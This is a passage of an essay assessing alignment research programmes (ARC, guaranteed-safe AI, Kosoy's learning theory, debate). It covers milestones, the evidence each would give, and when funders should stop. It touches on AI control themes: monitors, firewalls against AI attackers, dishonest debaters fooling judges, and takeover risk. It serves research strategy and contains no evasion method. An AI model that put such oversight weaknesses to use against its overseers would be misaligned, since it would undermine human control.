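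Engineering would take the most people. In *My research methodology*, Christiano expected applied work to exceed the theory by orders of magnitude, because people would have to write and debug the code, collect data, and deal with every difference between the idealised training process and the messy one companies use. If the theory took five people ten years, 100 times as much work would be 5,000 person-years, or 1,000 people for five years. Only large AI companies and governments could supply that many people. AI might do much of the work, since it is easier to specify than the theory. Anthropic reported in August that its automated researchers beat 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours each, at reducing ten known alignment failures.

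Christiano is now better placed to argue for adopting an expensive method, at least at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. But he is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board, and in his government job he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. He can't order anyone to use the method, and other companies would have to agree to it separately unless a regulator required it.

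A successful theory might also speed up the AI race. Another reader pointed out that a compact explanation of how a network performs a cognitive task could help companies build networks that do it more efficiently. That would lower the alignment tax, but it would also help developers who skip the safety work. ARC may therefore have to decide which results to publish before it knows how useful they are.

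### What makes a milestone informative

A milestone is useful if researchers state it in advance, could fail to reach it, and probably can't reach it without progress on the real difficulty. Reaching it is strong evidence of eventual success only if programmes that will succeed are much more likely to reach it than programmes that will fail. The table starts from Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance of success and uses invented figures for three milestones with the same deadline.

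| Milestone | Chance that a programme that will succeed reaches it | Chance that one that will fail reaches it | Chance of success if it is reached | Chance of success if it is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5% |
| Moderate | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Very hard | 30% | 2% | 63% | 7% |

Reaching the easy milestone provides almost no evidence, because nearly every programme reaches it. Reaching the very hard one would be very good news, but missing it lowers the estimate only from 10% to 7%, because even a programme on the right track would usually miss it. A funder deciding when to stop should use the moderate milestone, because a healthy programme would almost certainly reach it.

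A method could reach a milestone by luck if its estimate of one network's accuracy happened to be close. ARC sensibly wants to judge methods by their average error over many noisy copies of the network or, better, over networks trained from different random starting points.

ARC also uses a method called surprise accounting to rule out explanations reached by brute force. Every check that could have come out differently adds to the surprise, measured in bits, and so does any part of the result left unexplained. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training used to find it. For its 10-weight network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights added 14 bits. Comparing two coefficients in each of four regions added another 4. In two more regions the coefficients had to agree to about one part in 2¹¹, which added 22. The total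 of 40 bits is about as surprising as a one-in-a-trillion coincidence, and training plausibly had to select that strongly to find the network. Checking every region of a much deeper network would add more bits than its weights contain, so a complete list of checks would not count as understanding it.

### ARC's milestones

Winer says good toy examples would be a "huge win". ARC needs to completely understand at least one problem with non-trivial structure in some simple model of computation. Until it does, its researchers are looking for explanations without knowing what form they take. This is a moderate milestone that needs no large network or real data, but it's hard to imagine ARC succeeding at anything later without it.

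The next milestone is to match sampling on random recurrent networks, which can carry out any computation. ARC explains that any neural network can be rewritten as a computer program only slightly longer than the network's list of weights. An estimator that could match sampling on every program with a time limit, given suitable advice, would therefore satisfy the matching sampling principle for every kind of network. Random recurrent networks are a much easier case because nobody has chosen their weights to make estimation hard.

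ARC then wants researchers to find it "pretty easy" to understand trained networks with a few hundred weights. It doesn't expect anyone to understand models with billions of weights before that. Its public challenge is to match sampling on a 432-weight network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. That network is 13.5 times the size of the largest one ARC more or less understands, and going from 432 weights to a trillion would take about eight more jumps of that size. ARC hopes for an automatic method, so that each further jump needs more computing power but no new idea. Success by hand on this one network would be much weaker evidence than success with such a method.

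Christiano has suggested a larger test using the chess program Stockfish, which judges positions with a small neural network. Researchers would first set the network aside and study games in which both sides move at random. They would estimate White's chance of winning from a given position more accurately than they could by playing out random games with the same computing power. (If the true chance is 50%, playing 10,000 games gives a typical error of half a percentage point.) Christiano thinks this is probably very tractable, with an algorithm about as simple as the rules of chess. Researchers would then explain why the network's scores correlate with the results of those random games, which he calls very ambitious and perhaps halfway to explaining a language model. This explanation would be an excellent milestone because the network does something people value, the rules are completely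 known and outsiders could check the answer.

Christiano sets three conditions for achieving ARC's most ambitious goals:

1. ARC can find explanations for the behaviour of trained models automatically and efficiently.
2. The methods also work for models trained on real-world data, and separate learning about the environment from testing the model's machinery.
3. The resulting estimates are as good as ARC is aiming for, and can answer questions that sampling can't but that should be straightforward for anyone who understood the model.

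These conditions leave out specifying good behaviour, engineering at scale and adoption. His 10% is therefore the chance that ARC delivers a working method in time, which is higher than the chance that anyone uses it. If each of those three steps had an 80% chance of going well, all three would go well about half the time, and the 10% would fall to about 5%.

He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months. He published that forecast by 9 September 2026, so the six-month mark falls by early March 2027 and the twelve-month mark by early September 2027. In the same essay he called ARC's research his main focus for the next six months, so he will have to decide what to do next around the six-month mark.

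He gives no number for "significant". If ARC would discover 40% of failures by the end of the window, then reaching September 2027 without bad news would raise the chance of success from 10% to about 16%. But this works only if ARC has said what would count as bad news, and so far it has done so only loosely, in Winer's remark that continued failure to find a toy example would be a red flag. By mid-November, ARC had announced none of these milestones on its blog.

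### The milestones side by side

The other programmes have published fewer intermediate targets. Only one of the milestones listed for them here, the firewall, comes from a programme's own plans. The rest are based on gaps in the programmes' results.

| Milestone | What reaching it would show | What repeated failure would show | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: one structured toy problem fully understood | ARC knows what an explanation looks like in at least one case | ARC may be looking for something that doesn't exist | Not reached |
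| ARC: match sampling on random recurrent networks | Its methods can handle weights that a network reuses | They may work only when each layer has its own random weights | Not reached |
| ARC: routinely match sampling on trained networks with a few hundred weights | Researchers can find the explanations of what training adds | Explaining a network may be much harder than training it | Done by hand at 32 weights, partly understood at 432 |
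| ARC: explain a chess network | The methods work on a useful network | They may not extend beyond toys | No published result |
| ARC: Christiano's three conditions | A method is ready for engineers | The second assumption was probably wrong, or time ran out | Not reached |
| Guaranteed-safe AI: a verified firewall protects working infrastructure | Verification can keep out capable AI attackers | The specification or the hardware beneath it has gaps | Programme ends in late 2027 |
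| Guaranteed-safe AI: a certified accident limit holds in a system people didn't fully design | World models can be accurate enough outside computers | Guarantees may be limited to software | Not reached |
| Learning-theoretic agenda: an efficient learner with a guarantee that covers irreversible mistakes | The theory can deal with the kind of harm that matters most | It may apply only where every mistake is recoverable | Efficient only in one special case without such mistakes |
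| Learning-theoretic agenda: the theory correctly predicts how an ordinary trained network generalises | It applies to the AI that companies build | A safe design may need a different kind of AI | Low priority |
| Debate: honest debaters win on questions with hidden errors that neither side can find | Training can achieve what the theorem allows | Real training may not find the honest strategy | Theorem proved, simpler debates tested |
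| Debate: the judge learns something that a model knows but can't break into pieces | Debate can pass Christiano's hard case | Developers need another way to reach such knowledge | Not reached |

A certified accident limit takes a long time to test. If the certificate allows one serious violation per 1,000 days of operation, the system would have to run for about 3,000 days without a violation before an outsider could be 95% confident that the limit held. Thirty plants running the same system could collect that evidence in 100 days, provided no single fault could affect them all at once. A limit on much rarer catastrophes would be impossible to test this way, so regulators would have to rely on the proof and its world model.

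To test debate on a hard case, researchers could train a model on a process whose rules they know, hide those rules from the judge, and see whether debate gets the right answers out of the model. Because they know the rules, they could tell if a dishonest debater had fooled the judge.

### How milestones can mislead

A proof can be correct without addressing the problem it was meant to help solve. COLT's *Conference Program* for 2026, from the main annual meeting on learning theory, includes a paper by Kosoy on "ambiguous online learning", which is good evidence that specialists find her mathematics sound and interesting. But the reviewers had no reason to consider whether it applies to AI systems that learn from people. ARC's estimates could have the same problem. One reader of Christiano's essay trained a probe to detect whether a model treated one equation as implying another. The probe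 worked well on one wording of the problem but did little better than chance when the reader reworded it, so a label that fits in one setting may not describe what the model is tracking.

Success on random networks can mislead, because ARC could solve one random architecture after another, and learn something each time, without ever handling a structure that training created. Hilton calls the random case part of the base case of an induction, and the base case is often easy even when the theorem is false. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 but not for n = 40. Another result on random networks should therefore change the estimate very little, unless the networks are recurrent.

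People can also claim a milestone that nobody can check. Another reader of Christiano's essay says that he has already solved the 432-weight network. According to a summary written by Claude Fable, his analysis gives an accuracy of 0.953019, the same figure he got from sampling. Sampling needs about 45 billion runs before its typical error falls to one in a million, so agreement to six decimal places may only mean that the analysis sorted the errors in one sample into categories, which always add up to the total. His code was private, though he offered to show it to ARC. ARC's own test would settle the matter by requiring the method to match sampling on fresh networks with the same amount of computing power.

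The hardest problem to guard against is a target that changes after researchers miss it. ARC once used surprise accounting as its main standard of understanding, but it now concentrates on matching the accuracy of sampling, which it generally considers easier. It has good reasons for the change, since accuracy is simpler to measure and closer to what developers would use. But a success in 2027 would be judged by the easier standard. Christiano's third condition also refers to the quality ARC is "targeting", which ARC could lower later without appearing to break a promise.

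Britain's programme on guaranteed-safe AI raises the same issue. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical work, but Ammann has moved it away from that aim. The programme could now meet all its aims without showing whether frontier AI can do this, so a verified firewall in 2027 shouldn't count as evidence for verified gatekeepers around general-purpose AI.

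The simplest protection against shifting targets is to have an outside group run the test. Before ARC starts work on a milestone, it could give that group the definition, the computing budget and the target date. The group would train networks that ARC had never seen and publish the result, pass or fail. ARC could still change its mind about what matters, but everyone would know whether it had met the original target.

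### What partial success or an impossibility result would be worth

ARC could miss all three of Christiano's conditions and still produce something useful. Hilton stresses that a rare failure can become much more common when a model's circumstances change. A failure that occurs once in a billion test inputs might occur once in a thousand after an attacker learns how to trigger it. An estimator that worked only on small networks might still find such failures in the small classifiers that companies use as monitors.

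Training on mechanistic estimates could be useful even if it were no more efficient than ordinary training. The estimates might account for a disaster that never appears in the training examples, which ordinary training would ignore. Hilton expects the resulting models to make different kinds of mistakes from ordinary ones, so a company could run the two side by side and investigate when they disagreed. The model trained on mechanistic estimates might be worse at everyday work, though, because it would devote some of its capacity to rare events.

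Matolcsi gives ARC's full plan almost no chance, but he thinks the attempt has a decent chance of producing a neat practical technique. He compares this to sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activity into more readable parts, which came out of interpretability research with no detailed plan for solving alignment. He would judge ARC's by-products by the ordinary standards of interpretability research, so ARC would have to beat what another five interpretability researchers would have found. That is a fair test, but passing it would be much less than ARC's supporters are hoping for.

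A clear impossibility result might be worth more than most partial successes. Christiano would count it as a form of success. He thinks that if worst-case alignment is impossible, researchers will probably find "hard cases", simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. Experimenters could then check how close real training comes to those situations. Theorists would know which extra assumption they need and could look for evidence that it holds. MIRI and others who want a halt could show governments a specific argument instead of a general warning that the problem is hard.

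An impossibility result would be much more serious if it covered networks trained in the ordinary way than if it covered only specially designed circuits. If someone refuted ARC's no-coincidence conjecture by building a circuit with an extraordinary property and no short explanation, ARC would have good reason to doubt its first assumption. But current models could still turn out to be explainable, because a circuit designed to be inexplicable might have little in common with anything that training produces.

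Even a failed attempt to prove impossibility can help. Christiano points out that computer scientists who couldn't settle whether P equals NP learned why some kinds of proof can't settle it. Similar findings in alignment would be of little use to a developer with a deadline, but they would save later researchers from repeating the same attempts. People learn far less when a group simply loses hope, as MIRI's leaders did with their 2017 research push.

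### When funders should stop

Funders already attach conditions to grants for this work, but the conditions are not always useful. For example, part of Resolution's grant depends on how fast the organisation grows, and Resolution could meet those conditions without learning anything about alignment.

A reasonable deadline for ARC would be the end of Christiano's own window, in early September 2027. By then, ARC should either have fully explained one toy problem with non-trivial structure or have an automatic method that matches sampling on fresh 432-weight networks. If it has done neither, funders should stop paying for it to grow, and the researchers should seriously consider other work. Both should act sooner if the compute needed to explain a network clearly grows faster than the compute needed to train it and nobody has an idea for fixing this.

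If this is a moderate milestone like the one in the table, missing it would cut ARC's chance of success from 10% to about 1.6% on the earlier figures. The benefit Christiano expects would fall in proportion, from 0.4 percentage points of takeover risk to about 0.06. Divided among five researchers, that is about 0.012 points each, the same as if the 500 people in mainstream alignment work together removed about 6 points. A funder who thinks the mainstream does better than that should move the money there, and one who thinks it does worse could reasonably keep funding a small team. Neither should fund fifty people until ARC has found its toy example.

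The same rule would be too harsh for Kosoy. Her group costs about as much as one or two engineers at an AI company, and a theory that starts from foundations will take longer to produce anything testable. But she could name the next theorem she aims to prove and a date for it. A guarantee for learners that can make irreversible mistakes would be a good choice, because without it the theory leaves out the disasters it is meant to prevent. Funders can be less patient with debate researchers, who can run experiments now. If honest debaters kept losing on questions with known answers, and stronger models and more training didn't help, funders should stop paying for larger experiments until the theorists find out why.

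ARIA cancelled its machine-learning work in 2025 because frontier models had progressed, not because the work had failed. Other funders should follow this precedent by no longer paying for theorems that a general-purpose model could soon prove in an afternoon, and should instead fund people who can decide which theorems are worth proving.

The continued success of current methods could also be a reason to stop, but a weak one until it has lasted for several generations of models. The research costs little as insurance, and it would be hard to reassemble a team of specialists if those methods later failed. A very short deadline is a better reason. If broadly superhuman AI were clearly six months away and ARC still had no toy example, its researchers would do more good by helping a company test and monitor the models it already had.

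If the research stops, for whatever reason, funders should set aside enough money for the researchers to write up what went wrong, including which methods failed, on which networks, and what each attempt cost. A later group, or an AI system, could then start from the step that failed.
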